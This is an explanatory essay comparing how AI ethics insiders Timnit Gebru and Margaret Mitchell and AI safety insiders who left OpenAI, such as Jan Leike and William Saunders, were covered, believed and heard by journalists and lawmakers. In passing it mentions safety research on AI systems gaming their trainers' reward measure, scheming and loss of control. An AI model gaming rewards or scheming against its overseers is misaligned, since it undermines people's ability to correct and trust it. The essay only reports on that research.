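# Why AI ethics insiders and AI safety insiders were believed to different degrees

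## Who is being compared, and what does it mean to be believed?

Google forced out the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and fired her colleague Margaret Mitchell the following February. The two had led the company's Ethical AI team, and both had worked on a paper warning about large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. Starting in 2024, several researchers left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and later its rival Anthropic, warning that more capable AI could end in catastrophe. Many observers think journalists and lawmakers took these researchers more seriously than they had taken Gebru and Mitchell.

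Everyone in this comparison is an insider, meaning a current or former employee or board member of an AI company who speaks publicly from that experience. The press tends to call such people whistleblowers, a term for insiders who disclose wrongdoing or danger. The law defines the term more narrowly than newspapers do.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Gebru and Mitchell come from AI ethics, a field of research and criticism centred on harms AI does now, such as discrimination, misuse of data, labour exploitation and environmental cost. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers usually explain a harmful system by the data, institutions and inequalities that shaped it, so they look for remedies in audits and regulation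 as much as in code. The field has two dedicated conferences, AIES and FAccT, which both began in 2018. Despite the label, both women have technical backgrounds. Gebru studied electrical engineering and took a doctorate in computer vision. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) described a career that began in machine learning and language generation. She dated her worries to 2015, when she showed a system she had built at Microsoft photographs of an oil depot explosion that had wounded dozens of people, and it commented on how great it was.

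The people who left OpenAI and Anthropic come from AI safety, a field of research and advocacy focused on preventing severe accidents, misuse and loss of control, above all from more capable future systems. Its early thinkers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, were concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned some of that concern into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming the measure that its trainers reward. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good, heavily influenced the field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) records the complaint that this and related ties have made the field ideologically uniform and closed to outsiders. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference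 of its own, and much of its newest work circulates as preprints and blog posts. William Saunders, a safety insider, said in his *Written Testimony* (2024) for the same Senate hearing that a company could plausibly build AGI within three years. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary.

The two fields also accept different evidence. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 78% of ethics papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety papers. About 10% of ethics papers studied people directly, compared with about 1% of safety papers. Silva and Oduro openly criticize the safety field and chose a narrow definition of it. Yet contrary to the popular picture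 of the field, they found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers dealt with controlling rogue systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most safety papers were about interpreting the internals of models, attacking models or training them to behave. So a safety insider who warns the public of catastrophe is not simply restating what the field publishes at conferences.

Researchers in both fields study why models are opaque and how people might supervise them, but the two groups seldom work together. Among 4,564 researchers with at least two relevant conference papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, but their keyword method also classed 51% of those researchers as mixed, so many work on both subjects. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined about 3,500 papers and judged that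 95.4% did not engage substantially with the other side's positions. Outright rejection was rare, at 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers.

The boundary between AI ethics and AI safety is disputed. *What Is AI Safety? (2025)* argues against confining the word "safety" to catastrophic harms from future systems, partly because this excludes experts on present harms from political deliberation. Mitchell lists safety among the goals of her work and told the senators that the solutions to current harms and to existential risk are "largely the same". She later signed an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring alongside nine former OpenAI employees, Fortune reported. Saunders told the senators that he and his fellow witnesses could find common ground.

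### The claim and its history

The claim being tested here, that safety insiders were believed more than ethics insiders had been, predates the OpenAI departures. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) compared Gebru's dismissal with the front-page coverage The New York Times gave Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, and asked how the risk would have changed "if we'd listened to Gebru". Mitchell had made a related complaint that May. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that she was upset with Hinton for not speaking out while he held power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal, and that she called it a privilege that he could skip over present harms to worry about something farther off.

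| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Google forces out Gebru; the company maintains that she resigned. |
| February 2021 | Google fires Mitchell. |
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google and warns that machines may outsmart people. |
| May–June 2024 | Senior safety researchers leave OpenAI, and thirteen current and former AI company employees publish a letter demanding a "right to warn". |
| September 2024 | Mitchell testifies to a Senate subcommittee beside two former OpenAI insiders. |
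| November 2026 | Silva and Oduro report that safety papers overtook ethics papers at leading conferences in 2025. |

### Five measures of reception

"Taken seriously" can mean several things. Reception, the way others responded to an insider, has five measures: attention, belief, standing, effect and personal loss.

Attention means coverage and audience. Gebru had it within a day of her exit. On 3 December, Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, was already treating her exit as part of a pattern. By the middle of that month, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition supporting her (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

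Belief means that hearers accepted the factual claims. It is the hardest of the five to observe, because people can write or read a long article about someone without thinking the person is right. The best evidence is a direct reply to a specific claim. Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, conceded that the paper Gebru had worked on "surveyed valid concerns" but faulted it for ignoring relevant research, which amounts to partial belief.

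A person has standing when others treat their views as worth seeking. The clearest sign is an invitation to testify. Mitchell wrote that the senators had invited her partly because she is a leading expert on AI transparency.

Effect means a change in a company or in the law. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cited the "right to warn" letter in its section on protecting whistleblowers. The letter thus influenced the drafting of policy, though a statute would count as a greater effect.

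Personal harm covers dismissal, harassment and legal threats. Gebru lost her job and then faced months of abusive tweets and emails. Departing OpenAI employees stood to lose all the equity they had earned if they broke a promise not to criticise the company. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) wrote to the company's chief executive about these non-disparagement agreements. Retaliation and career damage are normal for whistleblowers in any industry. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found retaliation in 57–67% of a sample of notable cases from 1978 to 2020, and damaged career prospects in 43–57%. Retaliation against an AI insider is therefore weak evidence of anything peculiar to AI ethics or AI safety.

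These measures can diverge. The signers of the June 2024 letter got plenty of attention, but it is uncertain how far they were believed. The New York Times covered the letter, and Hinton and two other eminent researchers endorsed it. Yet the journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), found the charges thin. In the Times article, the organiser Daniel Kokotajlo offered one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it. Newton acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail.

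Insiders can also have an effect without being believed. OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher terms from its exit agreements and set up an anonymous hotline, while a spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record. It had promised the new terms after a Vox report in May, before the June letter, so the letter did not prompt them. Mitchell's case shows that an insider can lose her job and still have standing, since she was dismissed in 2021 and appeared before the Senate three and a half years later, in 2024.

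### Credibility granted and credibility deserved

Even if the measures show a gap, it might still be fair. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's account of testimonial injustice helps identify when it is not. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) says this injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility because of prejudice. The hearer may miss out on knowledge, and the speaker is wronged as someone who knows things.

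Fricker's main example is the trial of Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson's lawyer shows that the attacker led with the left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled. The white jurors convict him anyway, and on Fricker's reading they sincerely believe he is guilty. She holds that hearers must match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, and that the jurors fail in this duty.

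A shortfall breaks that duty in a way that counts as injustice only when prejudice causes it. Fricker imagines a philosopher who discounts a man's opinion on ethics because a website lists him under medical sciences, when he is an ethicist. She does not count this innocent error as injustice. Even if a careless web search made the mistake a stupid one, it would not be a moral wrong against the ethicist.

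Prejudice need not concern race or gender. Fricker also describes journal referees with a dogmatic bias against a certain research method, who give anyone using it too little credit. She calls this injustice incidental because it stays within one setting. It becomes systematic when the prejudice follows a person through work, law, politics and the rest of life, as racial prejudice does. An engineer who dismissed audits and interviews as soft, no matter who carried them out, could do Gebru an incidental injustice. Discounting her because she is a Black woman would be a systematic injustice, and in principle both could happen in the same conversation.

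A little notation keeps the questions separate. Write *g* for the credibility that hearers granted and *d* for the credibility that the evidence deserved. The claim under test is

*g*(safety) > *g*(ethics).

Fricker's charge, applied to the ethics insiders, is

*g*(ethics) < *d*(ethics), because of prejudice.

Neither statement implies the other. Hearers might have judged the ethics insiders correctly and been too generous to the safety insiders, which would produce a gap without any testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. She holds that a single case of excess credibility does not wrong its recipient as a knower. She also does not treat credibility as a limited supply, since hearers can believe one speaker without believing another less. Front pages and witness seats are limited, though, so attention and standing can be shared unfairly even if belief cannot. Hearers might also have undervalued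 both groups equally, which would be an injustice without a gap. Later philosophers have widened the concept. Luzzi describes a case in which several prejudices operate together and the speaker suffers an injustice despite receiving due credibility.

The difficult part is estimating *d*, which has to be done claim by claim. Anyone with access to a language model in 2020 could test whether it produced degrading sentences about women or Black people. Saunders's statement that security flaws would have let hundreds of OpenAI engineers steal its most advanced systems could also be checked, but mainly by OpenAI. His three-year estimate for AGI was a forecast, so the senators could judge only his reasons for it. Hindsight is also a poor guide, because a warning that comes true may have rested on weak evidence at the time, and a hearer in December 2020 could weigh only the evidence available then.

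### Why the main cases cannot isolate a cause

Even proof that one group was believed more would not show why, because the groups differ in many ways at once. Gebru and Mitchell are women, and Gebru is Black. They worked for Google, criticised present harms, and lost their jobs in 2020 and 2021. The best-known leavers from OpenAI were mostly men who warned of future catastrophe and resigned in 2024. ChatGPT was released between these two waves of departures, in November 2022, and introduced language models to people who had never used one. The research audience had also changed. By Silva and Oduro's count, safety work rose from 0.5% of conference papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics work stayed between 5% and 7%.

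The possible causes of the gap are confounded, because topic, demography, year, employer and manner of leaving tended to vary together. If each factor had two values, 32 combinations would be possible, but the main cases are in or near just two of them. Someone who thinks gender explains the gap and someone who thinks the release of ChatGPT explains it can therefore cite the same people as evidence.

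The remedy is to compare other insiders who share only some features with the main cases. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) recounts Hinton's exit alongside Gebru's and Mitchell's. He also came from Google and still reached the front page of The New York Times, so having worked there cannot by itself have kept an insider from wide attention. But he is also a man, won computing's top prize, and left by choice to talk about a different danger, and his case cannot separate the effects of these advantages. OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for leaking. Newton still preferred his 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence to the open letter published the same day. One journalist's preference proves little about the press as a whole, but it does show that a safety insider can be fired and still get a hearing.

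The Senate hearing of September 2024 is a closer match because Mitchell and Saunders appeared before the same senators on the same day. Their subjects, former employers and gender still differed.

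## How were Gebru and Mitchell received after Google dismissed them?

The dispute that led to both women's dismissal began with a literature review, as Simonite (2021) reported in Wired in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, so the two decided to write a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Ethical AI team and one of Bender's graduate students. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", contained no new experiments. Its title likens a language model to a parrot that repeats bad language without knowing what it implies ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Mitchell expected people to find the paper boring, and an academic who read the submitted version called it "middle of the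 road".

### What the paper argued

The public learned what was in the draft within two days of Gebru's exit because Bender had given a journalist a copy. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) set out the draft's main warnings.

Training large models takes a lot of electricity and money. The draft cited a 2019 study led by Emma Strubell, which estimated that training BERT, a Google model used in its search engine, produced the equivalent of 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide, nearly as much as a round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco. For one especially energy-intensive training method, the estimate was 626,155 pounds. Each figure covers a single training run, and developers usually do many. Gebru and her coauthors argued that wealthy organisations get most of the benefit from large models, while climate change harms marginalised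 communities most.

They also worried about the training data. Developers collect as much text from the internet as they can, including racist and sexist language. Movements such as MeToo and Black Lives Matter try to change how people speak, but a model trained on a vast archive will not reflect the change. It will also underrepresent communities that write little online. When a dataset is too large to document, nobody can audit it properly.

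The draft also objected to the direction of research. Money and effort spent on models that manipulate language well can't go to systems that might understand it, or that might manage with smaller, better-chosen data. Finally, the draft warned that fluent text fools people. Someone could use a model to spread falsehoods about an election, and models can also cause harm by accident. In 2017, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and the mistake led to his arrest.

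Little of this was new to researchers. Kahn (2020) pointed out in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this* that the Allen Institute for AI had already published work on racist output from GPT-2. OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 discussed bias and environmental harm, and it won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The claims about bias therefore deserved a good deal of credibility in December 2020, whatever one thought of Gebru, because OpenAI had published much the same thing despite having a commercial interest in denying them.

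### How Gebru left Google

Google's managers knew about the paper by October 2020, when Jeff Dean, the head of research, told Gebru that he "would definitely learn from reading it", according to Simonite. A week before Thanksgiving, a vice president named Megan Kacholia summoned her to a video meeting and told her to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it by 27 November. Kacholia sent a list of the paper's faults to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, but told him only to read it to her. By Gebru's account, the list included the complaint that the paper was too bleak and the claim that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. She told MIT Technology Review that Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had carried out the order.

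On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team was stable. The other email went to an internal mailing list, Brain Women and Allies. Platformer printed it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because the documents made no difference and nobody was accountable for the results. She called her treatment "silencing marginalized voices" and suggested seeking outside pressure on the company.

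Kacholia replied the next day. She refused the conditions, wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, and said parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru was on a road trip and first heard the news from one of her staff.

Google says Gebru resigned. Dean told employees that she had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands, which included naming everyone consulted about the paper, and that the company accepted her decision. Gebru says Google fired her during a negotiation. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote on Twitter, according to Screenshot's *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google*. Data Center Dynamics reported that her colleague Alex Hanna backed her, calling it "incredibly wild" to get an email announcing the resignation of a boss who had not resigned.

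Kacholia's email is hard to reconcile with Google's claim that Gebru resigned. An employer who is merely accepting a resignation has no need to bring the date forward or cite the employee's conduct. But Gebru had herself raised the possibility of leaving, in writing, so "forced out" describes what happened better than "resigned" or "fired".

The two sides also disagreed about the review of the paper. Dean wrote that the team had shared the paper a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Staff wrote in their petition that the paper had passed the standard internal review five weeks before executives blocked it. Both accounts could be true, since Dean acknowledged that someone had approved the paper for submission. His complaint about missing research was weaker, because the draft had 128 references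 and mentioned several efforts to cut energy use and measure bias. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference later accepted the paper.

### How Google dismissed Mitchell

Mitchell was convinced that racism and sexism had played a part in Gebru's removal, and said so publicly. She wrote a script to search her corporate email for evidence. Google suspended her access in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported that Google said its investigation had found that she broke its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

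Mitchell's lawyers replied that Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity". The Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, had already said it was concerned that her suspension was retaliation.

Both sides agree that Mitchell ran the script but disagree about what she took and why Google reacted as it did. Sources inside the company told Simonite that she was retrieving her own notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. That could be true even if the script also copied files she had no right to remove. Outsiders could read Gebru's email and Dean's reply, but only Google could see what Mitchell had copied. A cautious reader in 2021 therefore had less reason to side with Mitchell over her dismissal than with Gebru over hers. The dispute had no bearing on whether Mitchell's warnings about language models were right.

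### What the press covered

Gebru's exit was a story about an employer that had pushed out a prominent Black critic and tried to suppress her research, and also about the technology she had criticised. The New York Times, as summarised by Newser, described the risks of AI and the lack of diversity in Google's workforce as "two thorny subjects" for the company.

Most of the headlines were about Google as an employer. Fortune's first-day headline was about worries that Google was silencing whistleblowers, and Platformer's was about the "withering email". ITPro's headline, *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*, did not mention language models. Neither did the headline of an NPR story on KAXE's site (2020), "Google employees demand company rehire Black scientist who spoke up about diversity". BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for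 Top AI Watchdog* described at least two years of internal disputes over harassment, racism and sexism.

Some journalists did lead with the technology. MIT Technology Review summarised the draft at length two days after Gebru's announcement, and VentureBeat ran a headline about research into "risks and inequality in large language models". Kahn explained the paper's criticisms and Google's financial interest in the subject, quoting a forecast that language software of all kinds would be a $22.3 billion market by 2025. Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) interviewed Bender and noted that search traffic for "large language models" went from zero to 100 in the week after Gebru's first tweet. Those numbers look like Google Trends scores, where 100 marks the busiest moment of the period, so they would show a sudden rise in interest but not how many people searched.

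These few headlines cannot show proportions for the whole press, but there are clear reasons for their emphasis on the workplace. In her email to the mailing list, the most vivid document in the case, Gebru never mentioned language models or said what the paper was about. She and her supporters also believed that the treatment of staff was the main issue. The paper's warnings were already familiar to specialists, so the dismissal was the news. If Google had approved the paper, it would probably have had a much smaller audience.

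Coverage of Mitchell's firing focused even more on the workplace. Kahn covered the paper's ethical concerns in part of one sentence and placed Mitchell's dismissal within a "growing wave of employee activism" at Google over issues from military contracts to sexual harassment. Both women received plenty of attention, but only some of it went to their technical warnings.

### Who took their side

VentureBeat reported that nearly 800 Google employees had signed the petition by the morning of 4 December, and their number more than tripled by the middle of the month. The signatories accused Google of research censorship and retaliation, and asked who had decided to block the paper and why. Someone could sign without having an opinion on the paper's claims about carbon emissions or training data, so the petition is strong evidence that people believed Gebru about her treatment but weaker evidence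 that they believed the paper.

Many AI researchers who read the paper found it uncontroversial, Simonite reports. Google objected mostly to its balance and omissions. The document that Bengio read out said Google had avoided the pitfalls, which in effect conceded that they existed.

Gebru's remaining colleagues went further than the petition. In mid-December the Ethical AI team wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demanding an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment. They also wanted an investigation into how the company handled complaints about working conditions, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2020). David Baker, a director, publicly quit over the affair after 16 years at Google. Bengio resigned in April 2021 and went to Apple. Fortune (2021) reported that he was leaving to pursue other opportunities, and Google had already cut his responsibilities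 in its February reorganisation. His departure is still often counted as a protest, and Gebru and Mitchell did regard him as an ally, though he may or may not have seen them the same way.

Not everyone sympathised with Gebru. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some colleagues avoided technical topics for fear of arguments about race and gender. Even some people who disapproved of her conduct thought the company had handled her badly. AIWI's *Timnit Gebru*, a case summary by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that a small group of academics outside Google dismissed her work as "advocacy" and "identity politics". Anonymous accounts joined in with the months of online abuse. The academics' labels lowered her credibility without addressing any claim in the paper. It is harder to establish whether prejudice lay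 behind them.

### Letters from Congress, but no known hearing

On 16 December 2020, two weeks after Gebru's exit, nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pichai. Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden led the letter, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker also signed it. The lawmakers asked about the dismissal and Google's rules for publishing research. According to *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, in the union newsletter alphabetworkers, they also raised the potential for bias in large language models, citing MIT Technology Review's coverage. So at least some lawmakers had noticed the technical warning as well as the employment dispute. Warren later wrote to OpenAI about its exit agreements, so she took up the cause of both groups.

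A second letter followed in June 2021, in which a group of Democratic senators urged Google to commission a racial equity audit. Booker and Wyden signed again, as did Mark Warner, Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal, according to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Google to conduct racial equity audit*. The senators cited Gebru's firing alongside other problems, including racist material on YouTube and a skin-condition app that worked poorly on dark skin (KPBS, 2021). By then her case had become an example of how Google treated Black people, and her views on language models were no longer getting attention.

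Simonite's account of the aftermath mentions no invitation for either woman to testify before Congress. Under congressional support, AIWI's summary of Gebru's case lists only a letter, which gives someone less standing than an invitation to speak. These omissions do not prove that no committee called on them between 2020 and 2023, but a hearing would have been an obvious thing to include. Mitchell's appearance in September 2024 came long after her dismissal was news.

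On 1 December 2020, the day before she lost her job, Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on rules to protect ethical AI researchers, "similar to whistleblower protection", Kahn reported. A group of Google employees took the idea to Congress the following year, according to VentureBeat. The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 therefore renewed a demand that ethics insiders had made from inside Google when fewer people were interested in AI companies.

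### What Google changed

Pichai told staff on 9 December that he would look into the circumstances of Gebru's departure. He apologised that the episode had "seeded doubts" and led some employees to question their place at the company. Gebru called this a non-apology because he took too little responsibility for what the leadership had done.

The review ended the day Google fired Mitchell. Dean said he was sorry that the company had not handled the situation "with more sensitivity". Google announced that it would count progress on diversity in executives' performance reviews and hire more human resources staff. It had just put its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, a Black vice president who reported to Dean. Fortune (2021) described the move as an attempt to stabilise the teams after months of chaos. Croak had shown interest in the parrots paper the previous autumn and asked to see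 a copy.

The women therefore had an effect on Google's diversity policy. Judging executives on their diversity results addresses the complaint in Gebru's email that nobody was accountable, though Google never said so. The changes to research were less welcome to people who shared her concerns. Dean promised firmer guidance on the company's priorities, which a Google source said meant more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial subjects. Reuters had reported in December that Google was telling researchers to strike a positive tone on such subjects. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained that lawyers had toned down a later paper on language models and removed references to Google's own technology. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

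Some outsiders penalized Google. The fairness conference that had accepted the parrots paper dropped the company as a sponsor. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. In April 2021, founding editors of a new AI ethics journal called for industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and for companies to set up whistleblowing mechanisms. Dean admitted the next month that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

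None of this slowed the development of language models. Gebru and Mitchell had asked in their paper whether the models were getting too big. In January 2021, between the two dismissals, Google announced the largest one built so far, Tech Brew (2021) reported, while inviting others to help probe the limits of such models. In May it said that language models would become more central to its search engine and voice assistant. Google could have accepted the warning and still decided that it could manage the risk, and it said it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI.

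"Ignored" fairly describes that decision, but not the response from journalists, fellow researchers and nine members of Congress, who paid attention within days and often took Gebru's side. A more accurate complaint is that people heard about the dismissals and largely missed the warnings, although the dismissals also brought the paper many of its readers.

### Their standing by 2026

Both women stayed in the field. In the week after her exit, Gebru took part in several workshops at NeurIPS, which over 20,000 people attended that year. She had job offers but told Simonite that she could not imagine returning to industry soon, and by June 2021 she was raising money for her own institute. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) started with more than $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. That was a substantial sum for a critic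 to raise, though tiny compared with the budgets of the companies she criticises. Mitchell stayed in industry, joining Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, where she became chief ethics scientist.

The paper also outlasted the dispute, and "stochastic parrot" became a common term for criticising language models. By 2026, some summaries of the case had reversed the emphasis of the early headlines. Democracy Now! introduced its August 2026 interview with Gebru, titled *Deep Unlearning* after her book, by saying that Google had fired her for writing a paper about the costs and racism of language models. This simplifies what happened by leaving out the email and the conditions, but it does tell the audience what she had warned about.

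In July of that year, Scientific American also included her in a feature on 28 scientists. In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, she called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and criticised companies for skipping basics such as proper documentation. On 30 September she received a Right Livelihood Award, an international prize founded in 1980 and often called the alternative Nobel. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honoured her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". The foundation chose its four recipients from 200 nominations in 72 countries, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026).

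These honours show that foundations, science journalists and civil society held Gebru in high regard. They are much weaker evidence of what the people who build or regulate AI thought of her, and by the time of the award she disagreed with many of them about what the danger was. The day after the award, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argued that claims of existential risk are overblown. In her view, company leaders present faulty products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so they can avoid liability under existing laws.

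## How were the people who left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety received?

The first safety researchers to leave OpenAI in 2024 attracted far less notice than Gebru had. William Saunders had worked there for three years, finally on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He resigned in February 2024 and kept fairly quiet until the summer. In a podcast interview that July, he asked whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic, and said he had not wanted to work for the Titanic of AI. He thought the company's leaders put new products ahead of the work needed to prevent a disaster.

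Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, followed in April. He wrote on an online forum popular with safety researchers that he had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He was judging the company's leaders rather than reporting anything they had done, so outsiders had little to check. Few people outside the field noticed until more senior colleagues left in May.

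### Sutskever, Leike and the end of the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, announced on 14 May that he was leaving. He made no allegations and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Reporters still treated his exit as a safety story, because he co-led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike and had voted with the board to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous November. Sutskever got a great deal of attention, but he had given no warning for people to believe or disbelieve.

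Leike resigned at the same time and explained why on X three days later. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Most reports quoted his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought the company was neglecting subjects including security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society, so his complaint overlapped with AI ethics. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team that week and moved its work into other research groups.

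Reporters could check one of Leike's charges, that his team had struggled to get computing power. When OpenAI announced the team, it promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

Altman conceded Leike's general point almost at once, writing that he was "right we have a lot more to do". He was not admitting much, since he did not say what OpenAI had done wrong. But nobody at OpenAI publicly questioned Leike's competence or his account of why he left, whereas Google's managers spent the first days after Gebru's exit disputing whether she had resigned and whether her paper was good enough.

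### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind employee. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton endorsed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

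The signatories listed dangers from both fields: deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. They argued that AI companies know a lot about these risks and have little obligation to tell governments, which leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

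1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money an employee has already earned.
2. To set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

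All four concern what employees may say. The letter was therefore as much about the workplace as Gebru's email to her colleagues was, but the New York Times headline was "OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance". This time the headline conveyed the technical danger, partly because Kokotajlo told the paper he believed there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

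His complaint about Microsoft's testing could be confirmed in a way that number could not. Microsoft later withdrew its denial and confirmed to the Times that it had tested a new version of Bing in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Readers who dismissed the letter as vague in its first week, as Casey Newton more or less did, did so before Microsoft's correction.

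### What OpenAI and lawmakers did in 2024

OpenAI created a safety and security committee on 28 May, eleven days after Leike's posts. Altman sat on the committee, which made it a weak check on him. The company announced in the same statement that it had begun training its next leading model. Altman left the committee in September, and it became a board committee with the power to delay releases. OpenAI never credited Leike. The timing makes his influence likely, though a new board was already reviewing how the company was run.

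Lawmakers wrote letters, as they had about Gebru. In July, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to the problem of controlling superintelligent systems, and what it was doing to let employees raise concerns. Altman answered publicly that the company would devote at least that share to safety "across the entire company", a broader commitment that was easier to meet. He also said OpenAI would give the government's AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. The nine members of Congress who wrote to Google in 2020 obtained no comparable promise about language models.

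The safety insiders also got a hearing sooner. Saunders appeared at the September 2024 hearing seven months after he resigned, alongside the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and Mitchell, who had waited three and a half years. Some of that difference must be due to timing, because Congress held many more hearings on AI after the release of ChatGPT than before it. Kokotajlo also kept his standing. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others about the arrival of superhuman AI.

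Their effect on legislation was slower and less certain. Kokotajlo and Saunders publicly backed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which protects some employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Those provisions nearly meet two of the letter's four demands. But SB 1047 had contained whistleblower protections before the letter appeared, so the signatories strengthened a case legislators were already making. SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic risks also reflects the safety field's idea of danger, and it generally wouldn't cover an employee in Gebru's position who was worried about biased output or energy use.

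Leaving over safety did little harm to the careers of well-known researchers. Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after resigning, and Sutskever's new company raised $1 billion within months. But Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing OpenAI's exit terms, though the company later let him keep his equity.

### "Doomers" and effective altruists

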